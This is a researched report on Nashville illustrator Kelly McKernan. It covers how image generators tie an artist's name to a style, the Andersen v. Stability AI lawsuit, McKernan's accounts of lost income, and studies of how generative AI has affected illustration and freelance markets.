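# Kelly McKernan on generative AI and illustrators' incomes

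## Who is Kelly McKernan, and how did their name become an AI prompt?

Kelly McKernan, who uses the pronoun "they", is a painter and illustrator in Nashville, Tennessee, and a prominent critic of AI image generators. These programs, including the widely used Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, make pictures from written descriptions. McKernan says that people use them to make pictures in McKernan's style, and that this has cost McKernan income and commissions (paid orders for particular pictures, such as book or album covers). In January 2023, McKernan and two other artists sued three of the companies behind the software. The case is still running, but McKernan is no longer a plaintiff.

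### A career built on small orders

McKernan graduated from Kennesaw State University in Georgia in 2009 and has worked as a full-time artist since 2012. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, Butterick (2023), their lawyer at the time of the suit, described McKernan as an independent artist who paints in watercolour and acryla gouache, an opaque acrylic paint. McKernan sold the originals through galleries and an online store and took private commissions. They also illustrated books, comics and games, taught workshops and travelled to comic conventions. Most of this work is for small clients, one painting or illustration at a time. Karla Ortiz, who sued alongside McKernan, by contrast has credits on big-budget film, television and video-game projects.

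Much of McKernan's audience came from DeviantArt, a website founded in 2000 where artists post their work and comment on each other's. McKernan joined in 2002, while still in high school. They posted for the love of it at first, and told Woods and Ma in *Artists file class-action lawsuit saying AI artwork violates copyright laws* (NPR, 3 February 2023) that they had been "very eager for feedback and community". McKernan kept posting for two decades and built a solid following. This also left years of their pictures on the open web, with text attached, where software could collect them.

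### How a generator learns a name

An image generator learns to make pictures from training data made up of images and captions. Stability AI, the London company that released Stable Diffusion, used a dataset called LAION-5B. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represents the artists, puts the dataset's size at 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. The dataset holds the pictures' web addresses rather than the pictures themselves, so a developer must download each picture before training on it.

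In rough outline, the developer's training software adds random visual noise to a picture, a little at a time, until only static remains. The model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, receives a noisy version with the picture's caption and predicts what noise was added. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next prediction closer. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can remove noise well enough to produce a convincing picture. Because it was trained with captions, it produces different pictures for different words.

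To get a new image, a user types a short description, called a prompt. The software turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the artists' *First Amended Complaint* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2023) calls a "CLIP embedding". The generator then starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the numbers to steer each step towards an image that fits the prompt.

In this process, an artist's name works like any other caption text. Captions containing the word "dog" mostly accompany pictures of dogs, so training ties the word to the look of a dog. Captions containing an artist's name accompany pictures of many subjects, but the pictures tend to share colours, brushwork and ways of drawing a figure, so training ties the name to those features. Someone can then ask for a lighthouse in the style of Kelly McKernan and get a lighthouse that McKernan never painted, with something of their look.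 A request that includes an artist's name to get that artist's style is a name prompt.

The artists alleged that the training images included more than thirty of McKernan's works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023). They had checked by searching for their own names on two websites that let anyone look through the LAION datasets. McKernan's DeviantArt username, "kellymckernan", appeared in the captions of some of the works. Thirty pictures is a tiny share of five billion, though the lawyers presented the examples they filed as a sample, not a full count.

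People disagree about whether the finished model also contains the pictures. Butterick calls Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool" that stores compressed copies of its training images and recombines them. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, told Woods and Ma that the models learn patterns from the images, including brushstrokes and styles, and that collage is the wrong comparison.

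The numbers mostly support Guadamuz. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive at the time, said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. Spread evenly over five billion images, two gigabytes is less than half a byte per image, which is less than one letter of text normally takes up. No compression method could store every picture in that space, but a model can memorise some of them. The researcher Nicholas Carlini tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 images that occurred especially often in the data and got 109 near-copies. DeviantArt cited that result in its own defence, as Judge William Orrick recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024).

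The storage question may matter less for McKernan's livelihood than it does in court. The artists conceded in their first complaint that an output image is unlikely to closely match any particular training image. But a picture that only resembles McKernan's work could still replace one that a buyer would have paid McKernan to paint.

### Finding the name in 2022

Midjourney opened a test version to the public in July 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August. McKernan at first saw the new image generators as a curiosity. Then McKernan learned that people were typing their name into prompts, more than 12,000 times according to Woods and Ma. Images began to appear online with McKernan's name attached. "I can see my hand in, but it's not my work," McKernan said of them, adding that they felt violated.

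It is unclear how McKernan's name first became popular among users. They probably didn't get it from the list of about 4,700 artists that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, promoted as examples of styles the generator could produce. The artists' lawyers later based part of their case on that list, but McKernan is not among the five plaintiffs whose names they say they found on it.

In November 2022 DeviantArt released DreamUp, a paid image generator that runs on Stable Diffusion. McKernan had been posting their pictures on the site for twenty years, and it was now charging for a tool trained on images like theirs, without paying the artists. NPR's reporters described McKernan as livid. McKernan began writing about it on social media, and when another artist asked them to join a class action, they agreed.

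By November 2023, according to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, the top internet search result for McKernan's name was an image someone had made in Midjourney by using that name in a prompt. This is a problem for an artist who sells directly to the public, because potential clients may see an imitation first.

### The lawsuit

On 13 January 2023, McKernan, Ortiz and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in California. They brought the case as a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position. They accused all three companies of infringing copyright, removing information that identified the artists, misusing the artists' names and competing unfairly. They also accused DeviantArt of breaking its contract with its members.

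McKernan could not pursue their own copyright claim because they had not registered their work with the Copyright Office, which US authors must do before they can sue. The copyright lawyer Tom James, writing in the Open Legal Blog Archive's *Case Update Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), calls this requirement uniquely American and notes that it does not apply to foreign works, so a foreign painter can have an easier time in a US court than an American one. At a hearing in July 2023, the artists' lawyers told Orrick that they were not asserting copyright claims for McKernan or Ortiz. On 30 October 2023 Orrick therefore dismissed both artists' copyright claims "with prejudice", which means that they cannot bring them again in this case. He did not decide whether training on McKernan's paintings was lawful.

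The same order dismissed nearly all the other claims, though it let the plaintiffs revise most of them. It left intact only Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works for training.

The artists filed a longer complaint on 29 November 2023, adding seven plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which had worked with Stability AI on Stable Diffusion. McKernan remained a plaintiff, but the new complaint divided the claims among different groups of artists, and Orrick's order of 12 August 2024 treated those claims very differently from one another.

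| Claim | Plaintiffs behind it | Ruling of 12 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Six artists with registered works, plus Ortiz against Runway | Goes ahead against all four companies |
| False endorsement and imitation of an artist's distinctive look, under the Lanham Act (US trademark law) | Andersen, Ortiz, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye and Grzegorz Rutkowski, against Midjourney | Goes ahead |
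| Removal of copyright information, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | All plaintiffs | Dismissed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | All plaintiffs, except that only DeviantArt users sued DeviantArt | Dismissed, with one more chance to rewrite it |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt users, against DeviantArt | Dismissed for good |

The artists' lawyers called the ruling a significant step forward, and it was for the case as a whole, because it allowed the central copyright claims to proceed to the exchange of evidence. But McKernan was not among the artists bringing those claims or the trademark claims. McKernan was part of the claims over copyright information and unjust enrichment and, as a DeviantArt member, presumably the contract claim, all of which Orrick dismissed. The artists had one last chance to revive the unjust enrichment claim, but they left it out of the next version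 of the complaint in autumn 2024, according to *Sarah Andersen plaintiffs file 2d amended complaint* (2024) on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

By the start of 2026 McKernan was no longer a plaintiff. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed on 13 January, lists eight plaintiffs: Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Brom, Kaye, Gregory Manchess, Jingna Zhang and Adam Ellis. Hawke Southworth, who had joined in 2023, is also missing. The statement gives no date or reason for either absence. Its account of earlier filings doesn't help to date the change, because it names only current plaintiffs even for documents from 2023, when McKernan was certainly in the case.

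McKernan could still have a stake in the outcome. The broadest class in the November 2023 complaint covered anyone in the United States who owned the copyright in a work the companies had used for training, even if it was unregistered. But the plaintiffs asked in January 2026 to refine their class definitions, so it is too early to say whether the class will include artists with unregistered paintings, or what those artists could recover.

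That question will probably wait until late 2027. On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the class certification hearing to 29 September 2027. He will then consider whether the named artists may represent the rest, as well as summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that this was the second extension of roughly three months that year, and that Stability AI opposed it. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the motions on 17 June 2027. In January the parties were still working towards a trial in April 2027, but the case now has no trial date.

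Orrick wrote that he did "not expect to grant any further continuances", and on 6 October he refused a request for more time on one set of written questions. The September 2027 date still stood when PayAuthors published its account on 17 October 2026. Orrick has not yet ruled on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. He said in 2024 that he would need evidence to decide it.

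## What has McKernan said AI did to their income?

In interviews since early 2023, McKernan has given broadly the same account, that small jobs dried up after AI image generators arrived and that they had trouble paying the rent. In one interview they gave figures showing a drop of about $10,000 a year. In another they said they did not know how much of their lost income was due to AI.

### The statements, from 2023 to 2026

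McKernan's earliest statement is about how badly art pays in general. "I almost barely make rent most months," they said in Woods and Ma's *Artists vs. AI* (2023), an episode of NPR's economics podcast from early that year. They said they could spend 30 hours on a painting and earn nothing until it sold. The generators had been public for about six months by then, but McKernan did not mention lost clients. NPR broadcast shorter versions on 3 February and 7 February, the second under the title *AI-generated images breach copyright law, artists say*. Neither included the remark about rent or anything else about McKernan's income.

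In July 2023 McKernan told KCRW, a Los Angeles-area public radio station, that they were struggling to pay rent while other people made a lot of money from McKernan's name and 15 years of McKernan's art. They also said that they were a single parent and that every job went towards supporting their child.

McKernan was more specific in an Associated Press story of 31 August 2023, saying "I had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short", which Fortune used as its headline (Noveck and O'Brien, 2023). McKernan had just complained that someone was profiting from their work, but did not say that AI had caused that month's shortfall. The reporters noted that McKernan had always found it hard to make a living as a visual artist, and that the pandemic had made it harder.

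Chow's *Kelly McKernan* (2023), a short TIME profile published on 7 September 2023, gave the first detailed account of lost work. McKernan had been getting several jobs a month, such as book covers for self-publishing authors and album art for Nashville musicians. Those jobs slowly disappeared as AI image generators became popular.

McKernan was most careful about the cause in Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives*. They said their income had dropped significantly in the past year. "I can't say for certain how much of that is due to AI," they said, though they felt that at least some of it was. They had gone back to teaching, partly because of the drop. The interview took place after the artists sued in January 2023, probably in late 2023 or soon after, since McKernan described the same drop and return to teaching in a podcast released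 in early 2024.

That podcast, an episode of the technology show Click Here, contains the only income figures McKernan gave in any of these interviews. MIT CSAIL Alliances, which connects MIT's computer science laboratory with companies, re-released the episode as *Generative AI*. McKernan said they typically earned "about 32 a year", meaning $32,000, but added, "This year I believe I made 22." That is a 31% drop, which the host rounded to a third. Because the episode came out so early in 2024, "this year" almost certainly means 2023. McKernan said they no longer made a living from their art and had taken a job as an adjunct, a college teacher without a permanent post, to make ends meet.

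These are rough figures from memory. McKernan did not say whether they were before or after expenses, or whether the usual $32,000 included any teaching. The figures also compare a typical year with a single bad one, and a freelancer's income can vary a lot from year to year. In early 2023, for example, McKernan was working for the rock band Evanescence, and a client like that could change a year's income considerably.

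McKernan's later statements add less. In May 2024, after a court hearing, McKernan posted on X about "REAL people suffering the consequences" of generative AI, quoted in Good Good Good's *Artist lawsuit against AI reaches milestone*, but gave no new figures. In Click Here's *Rage against the machine* (2026), broadcast on 24 April, McKernan said that the three or four projects a month that might have paid their rent had turned into "one to zero, like complete crickets". The episode reuses several quotes from the 2024 one, so the interview may be more than two years older than the broadcast, which makes it weak evidence of how McKernan is doing in 2026.

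The figures are consistent with each other. Going from three or four jobs a month to one or none means losing 24 to 48 jobs a year. If that lasted a full year and the rest of McKernan's income held steady, a $10,000 fall would mean each lost job paid roughly $210 to $420. Three or four jobs a month at those prices would bring in about $600 to $1,700, which could plausibly cover rent. McKernan gave no prices in these interviews, so this calculation only checks that the two accounts don't contradict each other.

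### How AI could cost McKernan money

AI can reduce an artist's income most directly when a buyer uses a generated image instead of paying the artist to make one. McKernan told TIME that someone who needed a book cover could now type McKernan's name into a program and get something "close enough and good enough" at a fraction of the price. They told Creative Bloq that this was already happening with small self-publishing authors. These authors are likely candidates for switching because they usually pay for covers themselves, often before the book has earned anything.

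McKernan did not name an author or musician who had switched to AI, in these interviews or in the May 2024 post. That is not very surprising, since an author who generates a cover has no reason to tell the illustrator they might have hired. McKernan's evidence is that orders fell at about the time the generators spread, but an illustrator cannot tell from a drop in orders alone what caused it.

McKernan said in the 2024 podcast that the artists in the lawsuit could document the damage to their income, according to MIT CSAIL Alliances. McKernan did not go through any records on air.

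McKernan also complained about people selling imitations. McKernan told KCRW that people were uploading generated images to Redbubble and other print-on-demand sites, which print sellers' designs on posters, shirts and other goods as customers order them. McKernan said these people put McKernan's name in the images' metadata (descriptive information attached to a file) and were "making a steady living off of that". In the longer NPR interview, McKernan told Woods and Ma that seeing people try to sell these pictures had turned McKernan's discomfort into anger.

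McKernan gave no shop names or sales figures, and outsiders can't normally see what a seller on such a site earns. A sale costs McKernan money only if the customer would otherwise have bought McKernan's own work. That is more likely here than with most generated images, because a shopper who finds a poster by searching for McKernan's name is probably looking for their work.

For a time, the top search engine result for McKernan's name was a Midjourney imitation of their work. This is probably the best documented of McKernan's complaints, since anyone could have run the same search. The effect on their income is unknown, because McKernan did not say how many enquiries they used to get through search engines or whether the number fell.

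Some of the lost income may have come from McKernan painting and showing less. They told KCRW that they were worried about putting new work online because it would be "essentially used to replace me". They told Creative Bloq that before joining the lawsuit they had stopped painting because they felt there was no point. If an artist finds clients by posting pictures, AI could reduce their income by discouraging them from painting and posting, even if no client ever used a generator.

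By early 2024 McKernan was trying a defence called Nightshade, a program that changes a picture's pixels in ways that people can't see but that mislead a generator trained on it. McKernan told the podcast that they had just finished a piece for Nightshade's developers to treat, and would be one of the first artists to use the program. It might make them more willing to post new paintings, but it can't protect the older ones that AI companies have already copied.

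McKernan has also spoken about other artists' jobs, telling TIME that companies were letting go of concept artists, illustrators, graphic designers and stock artists and saying they were moving to AI. In the 2024 podcast, McKernan said that entry-level work was disappearing for their students. McKernan named no companies and, as a freelancer with mostly small clients, was passing on what they had heard. Karla Ortiz, who works in film and games, told Noveck and O'Brien that she had been part of several productions that used AI imagery. Her account is first-hand evidence that studios use the software, but not that they cut jobs because of it.

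### How often did people use McKernan's name?

Reporters have given different counts. In February 2023, Woods and Ma reported over 12,000 prompts. Seven months later, Chow wrote in TIME that there was evidence of more than 11,000 images in McKernan's style on Midjourney's Discord server alone. At the time, Midjourney's users typed many of their prompts into shared channels on Discord, a chat service, where other users could see them.

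Neither report explains who did the counting or how, so any explanation of the difference is partly a guess. TIME's report is later but has the lower number, so growth over time can't explain the difference unless TIME used an older count. More likely, the reporters were describing different things. Woods and Ma gave NPR's number as a count of prompts and did not limit it to one generator, while TIME's number covers only images on Midjourney's server.

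Later writers have mixed the two up. Good Good Good reported in May 2024 that Midjourney had used McKernan's style to create over 12,000 images. In *Artists Against AI*, a post for a law review, Quinn also says that users created over 12,000 images with McKernan's name attached.

One prompt usually produces several images, so a count of prompts can't stand in for a count of images. *My Month with Midjourney*, an essay about using the program in late 2022, describes how a prompt returned a grid of four pictures, after which the user could ask for a new set, variations on one of the four, or a larger version of it. At four pictures per prompt, 12,000 prompts would have produced 48,000 images, while 11,000 images could have come from 2,750 prompts. Whoever searched for the name may also have counted some requests more than once, if the prompt's text appeared again with each new version of a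 picture.

Whichever number is right, it shows that McKernan's style was popular, but not how many people entered the prompts, since one enthusiast could enter dozens in an evening. It also doesn't show how much of each picture came from McKernan, because users can put several artists' names in one prompt. McKernan told The New Yorker in 2023, in a remark that Good Good Good quoted, that the software had mixed their work with other artists'.

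### From prompts to lost commissions

Most of the people who typed McKernan's name into a prompt were never going to hire them, so the host of the 2024 podcast was wrong to treat every such prompt as a lost job. She said that each time a stranger used McKernan's name to make a picture, that was "one less illustration needed from the real Kelly McKernan". At three or four jobs a month, McKernan would have needed between 250 and 330 years to paint 12,000 illustrations.

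Nobody knows how many people who used McKernan's name in a prompt would otherwise have commissioned work, and any estimate of lost income depends heavily on that number. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical calculation. It assumes 12,000 name prompts, a made-up price of $300 per commission, and a normal workload of 3.5 commissions a month, the middle of the range McKernan gave.

| Name prompts that replaced a sale (invented) | Lost commissions | Equivalent in normal workload | Lost income at $300 each |
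|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 120 | 34 months | $36,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 3.4 months | $3,600 |
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 |

If one prompt in 100 replaced a $300 job, the loss would be more than McKernan's whole income in a typical year. If one in 1,000 did, it would be about a third of the $10,000 fall they reported. About one in 360 would explain the entire fall. That doesn't seem impossible, but McKernan's interviews don't show the real rate.

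AI could have reduced McKernan's income even if the rate were zero. An author can type "woman in a glowing forest, art nouveau" and get a usable cover without naming any artist. If that author would otherwise have hired McKernan, McKernan has lost a job, but a search for McKernan's name would miss it. McKernan's real losses could therefore be larger or smaller than any estimate based on name prompts.

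### What else could have lowered McKernan's income?

McKernan was less cautious in the 2024 podcast than with Creative Bloq, saying without qualification that they were teaching "because I've been losing work to the AI". The account they gave Creative Bloq is more reliable. To know how much income they lost to AI, McKernan would need to know what they would have earned had the generators not existed, which no artist can observe about their own career.

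Other possible causes include the pandemic and the ordinary difficulty of living from art, both of which the Associated Press mentioned. In *Kelly McKernan*, an undated Dark Art Society Podcast interview, McKernan and the host both complained a bit about how hard it is to make a living as an independent artist, according to the episode's description. McKernan's remark to NPR about barely making rent also suggests this difficulty. Being $200 short in August 2023 may have been a worse version of a problem they already had.

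The campaign against the generators also took time away from painting and looking for clients. Noveck and O'Brien described McKernan and Ortiz as throwing themselves into the legal fight. McKernan presents the teaching job as a result of lost income, and it probably was at first, but it also left them less time for commissions. They had taught before, too. Click Here reported that McKernan had supported themselves for 15 years mostly through art, "along with some teaching".

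The best reason to think that AI played a real part is that McKernan said the small projects fell away. A cheap cover for a self-published book is the sort of job where a generated picture is most likely to be good enough, while a general slump would probably have hit their gallery paintings and larger clients as well. McKernan could test this with monthly invoices from before and after the summer of 2022, sorted by type of work, but the totals they gave the podcast don't separate covers from paintings. Even full accounts wouldn't show whether other illustrators had the same bad year for reasons unrelated to AI.

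## Do studies of the illustration market show the same loss?

Most researchers who have studied illustrators, or the sites where they work, found that human artists did worse after AI image generators appeared, though the size of the loss varies a lot. Designers and artists on one large freelance site lost about 5% of their earnings there, while sales of human-made pictures on a stock-image site fell by 28%. One team found no measurable effect on image work. On a Chinese commission site, orders more than tripled as prices fell by almost half. None of these researchers measured what happened to artists whose names people typed into prompts.

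### Estimating the counterfactual

Nobody can observe how much work illustrators would have had without the generators, so economists estimate it from other kinds of work that the generators shouldn't have affected. In this method, called difference-in-differences, they measure how much demand for each kind of work changed after the generators were released, then subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one.

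Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.2 million job posts that employers placed on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared posts for graphic design and 3D modelling with posts for data entry, audio services and video services.

Graphic design posts fell by about 30% after the generators were released. Posts for the three comparison jobs also fell, by about 14% on average. If graphic design posts had fallen by only 14%, there would have been 86 for every 100 posted earlier. Instead there were about 70, a shortfall of about 19%. Using a full statistical model, Demirci and colleagues estimate the shortfall at 18.49% for graphic design and 15.57% for 3D modelling. The version in the journal Management Science, also titled *Who Is AI Replacing?*, gives 17% for image creation as a whole.

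The method works only if both kinds of work would have followed the same path without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the release, but not whether they would have kept doing so. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) objected that demand for image work was already weakening before the generators arrived. The subtraction removes any decline that both groups share, but the estimate would overstate AI's effect if design had been about to fall faster than data entry for some other reason, such as the end of a pandemic boom in online business.

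The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. The table shows what the result for graphic design would have been with each comparison job alone. The percentages are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the audio figure is the least reliable because a typical country had only one or two audio posts a week.

| Comparison job | Change in its own posts | Implied effect of AI on graphic design posts |
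|---|---|---|
| Data entry | −22% | −10% |
| Video services | −13% | −20% |
| Audio services | −7% | −25% |
| All three | −14% | −19% |

All of these estimates point to a loss, but the largest is two and a half times the smallest. AI may also have affected the comparison group. If some employers used AI for data entry, subtracting the decline in data entry would understate AI's effect on design.

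### Jobs and earnings on freelance platforms

Job posts don't always lead to paid work. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, employers awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. Graphic design is also a much wider category than illustration.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) came closer to measuring income in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. They collected the work histories of 80,993 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, freelancers in design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less.

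The loss is small in dollars. The average freelancer in the data started a job only every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on the site, so 5.2% is about $10 a month. But the researchers saw only profiles still active in April 2023. The data therefore leave out anyone who had given up and closed their account, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't see work outside Upwork, so a freelancer who moved to private clients would look like one who had lost income.

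Hui and colleagues also found no sign that good reviews, high past earnings or a high hourly rate protected freelancers from generative AI, and if anything, the top freelancers did worse than the rest.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect on image work. The data covered every job post, bid and payment on a leading freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023. The researchers tested for a change after the release of the first public image generators and again after the release of ChatGPT. They suggested that the image generators of the time may not have been powerful or versatile enough to affect many jobs.

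Although the effect was not statistically significant, their best estimate is that image jobs fell by about 5% after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 1% rise. That range includes the 2.1% fall that Hui and colleagues found, but not a 17% fall. The teams used different comparison jobs and grouped image work differently, which may explain some of the difference in their results. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on online freelancing in Kenya, cites the conflicting results on image work as an example of how hard it is to measure AI's impact on particular kinds of freelancing.

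### Sales on a stock-image marketplace

The best evidence of substitution comes from a site that sells ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI-generated images as long as sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it did not accept AI-generated images of real brands, so Goldberg and Lam (2025) used pictures of brands as the comparison group in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They followed 3.28 million images across 1,841 search keywords, 395 of which were brands such as Starbucks.

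Samuel Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026 in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. The paper estimates that total sales rose by 82% in the markets that admitted generated images, but sales of other images fell by 28%. The number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by 29%, and they produced 15% fewer images. The average quality of their images rose slightly, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones.

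The site charges the same price for every image, so buyers did not choose the generated ones to save money. They may have found a better match among the many new images. A self-publishing author has a much stronger financial reason to use a generator instead of hiring an illustrator, though a commissioned illustration is made to order.

The estimates have changed a lot between versions. A year earlier, Goldberg and Lam estimated that total sales rose 39%, less than half the later figure, and that the number of active non-AI artists fell 23%. The direction of both changes has stayed the same, but the percentages depend on how the researchers analyse the data. They could also see only whether an image had ever sold, not each sale. If artists responded by making more branded pictures, the comparison group would have changed too.

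In the 2025 version, small specialised markets shifted furthest, and production in some moved almost entirely to AI. This might worry an artist with a distinctive niche, although a niche on this site means an unusual subject, not a personal style.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Anlatan, a US company, added a generator for this kind of art to its NovelAI service on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator struggled to keep characters consistent from panel to panel. The researchers therefore compared 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, using data up to March 2023.

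Illustrators posted 10.1% fewer pictures than they would have if their posting had changed in the same way as comic artists' did. Those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions cut back more, by 14.3%. Viewers also saved each illustration to their collections about 30% less often. Pixiv illustrators make money by turning viewers into subscribers and paying clients, so this could reduce their income. Kim and colleagues had no income data, however.

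The true effect may be larger, because comic artists also faced some AI competition and about a fifth of them also posted a lot of illustrations. The most prolific 1% of illustrators posted about 15% less, while the least active half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches or details. A drop in posting fits what McKernan has said about feeling discouraged from painting and sharing new work.

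### Where work grew

The study closest to McKernan's business, because it covers commissions, found growth. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers describe the picture they want and choose an artist. In October 2022 hackers stole NovelAI's image generator and put it online. It spread quickly in China, where few people had been able to use such software before. The researchers compared orders for full-body character drawings, which the generator did well, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought it did badly.

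The researchers reported that the average price of a character drawing fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%. Those three numbers can't all be right, because that fall in price and rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. The researchers took the numbers from a logarithmic scale without converting them to percentages. Converted, prices fell by about 47%, while orders rose by about 235% and revenue by about 76%.

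So the result is more dramatic than the researchers reported, but much less certain. They compared only one affected category with one other, so anything else that happened to character art that winter would look like an effect of AI. They also reported a standard error of two trillionths of a yuan on a price drop of 646 yuan, a precision that no market data could support.

Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it, so newcomers with generators did not take over. But the data ended in February 2023, which gave newcomers less than five months to build a reputation. An artist would also need to finish nearly twice as many pictures to earn the same amount at almost half the price. That might be miserable for someone who painted every picture by hand but fine for someone who used AI to work faster, and the researchers didn't know which artists used AI.

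Some customers also want a human artist for reasons that have little to do with the finished picture. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studied Chinese commission communities that use Mihuashi and similar sites. Customers there knew about AI generators but kept hiring people because they valued the artist's effort and enjoyed working with artists.

Some evidence points to new demand elsewhere, though most of it comes from companies with a stake in AI. OpenAI and Upwork reported in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) that clients offered about 52% more for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same category and month. But that figure covers all kinds of freelance work, and AI-related projects also included slightly more tasks on average. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September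 2025 and April 2026. Adobe sells AI tools, and more job postings don't necessarily mean more small commissions.

Artists who use generators may gain. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, found that the tools made artists considerably more productive over time. However, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that 36% of the illustrators they studied produced worse final work with AI, because the loss of motivation outweighed the help. Most of that group also stopped earlier. Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators on Pixiv went on to post mainly AI-generated work.

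### What illustrators report in surveys

Surveys are more recent and ask about income directly. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professional artists, mostly in North America and Europe, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers checked the portfolios or other credentials of artists recruited online. About 54% of respondents said AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral, while 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

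People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it than people who haven't. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that presenting their survey as a study of workplace impacts may have drawn stronger and more negative responses. The 43% is interesting because 99% of respondents disliked generative AI, yet many did not say that it had cut their income.

A survey of British photographers shows how much non-response can matter. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a poll by the Association of Photographers, which about 600 of its estimated 3,000 members answered. If 58% of respondents lost work, that is about 350 people, so the true share of members could be anywhere from 12%, if nobody else lost work, to 92%, if everybody else did. The respondents' income rose by 10% that year. A photographer can lose a job to AI and still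 earn more that year, so the number of people who lost work is a poor measure of how much money they lost.

The wording of a survey invitation can add to the problem. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, an invitation to a UK survey, tells readers before they start that some illustrators are already seeing reduced fees and style imitation, and that the association will use the answers to inform decision-makers. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, both associations belong to the coalition behind a campaigning report on AI's harm to creators. They have good reason to gather this evidence, but illustrators with nothing to complain about may not reply.

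Surveys can also miss losses, because illustrators who have left the profession are hard to reach. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports slowing income growth in a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, but this could have many causes besides AI.

Individual accounts vary just as much. One illustrator and graphic designer told Jiang and colleagues, "I now survive on a single freelance contract". Another illustrator, who also makes traditional prints, said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, Sasha Lsrblst, who has worked for Adobe and Universal, said finding clients had become even harder and that he was seriously considering another career for the first time in 16 years. Someone else in the article said, "we are the busiest we've ever been right now".

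### Book covers, album art and named artists

None of these researchers reported separate results for self-published book covers or album art. Mihuashi has a category for covers, but Zhang and colleagues left it out because they thought the generator might have partly affected it, which made it unsuitable as a comparison. They did separate commercial orders from personal ones, and a book or album cover would normally be commercial. Commercial orders changed much less than personal ones, and their prices fell by only about 9%.

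Other evidence suggests that cheap jobs are the most exposed. Liu and colleagues found that after ChatGPT came out, job posts fell by about 26% in the affected lower-budget markets and by about 17% in the affected higher-budget ones. Those markets were mostly for writing and programming, so the finding only indirectly supports McKernan's account that their small commissions disappeared first.

The platform data is also getting old. Apart from the stock-image study, it all ends between February and August 2023, and image generators have improved a lot since then. It covers part of the year in which McKernan reported their drop in income, but can't show whether the market later recovered or got worse.

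The 5.2% fall in earnings is an average, so it can't be used to tell how much any one artist lost. Everyone could have lost a little, or one artist in twenty could have lost everything. A 5.2% fall from McKernan's usual $32,000 would be about $1,700, a sixth of the drop they reported. But McKernan built their audience on DeviantArt and through galleries, so the earnings of Upwork freelancers may be a poor guide to how McKernan's clients behaved.

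Kim and colleagues' comparison of franchises such as Pokémon and Genshin Impact comes closer than any other study to isolating the effect of imitation. Viewers' interest in human-made illustrations of a franchise fell more where AI users posted more pictures from it. Illustrators also seemed to post less, but that link could be due to chance. This is evidence that generated pictures compete most with human pictures of the same subject. It doesn't separate the effect of copying an artist's style from the effect of cheap, plentiful images in general.

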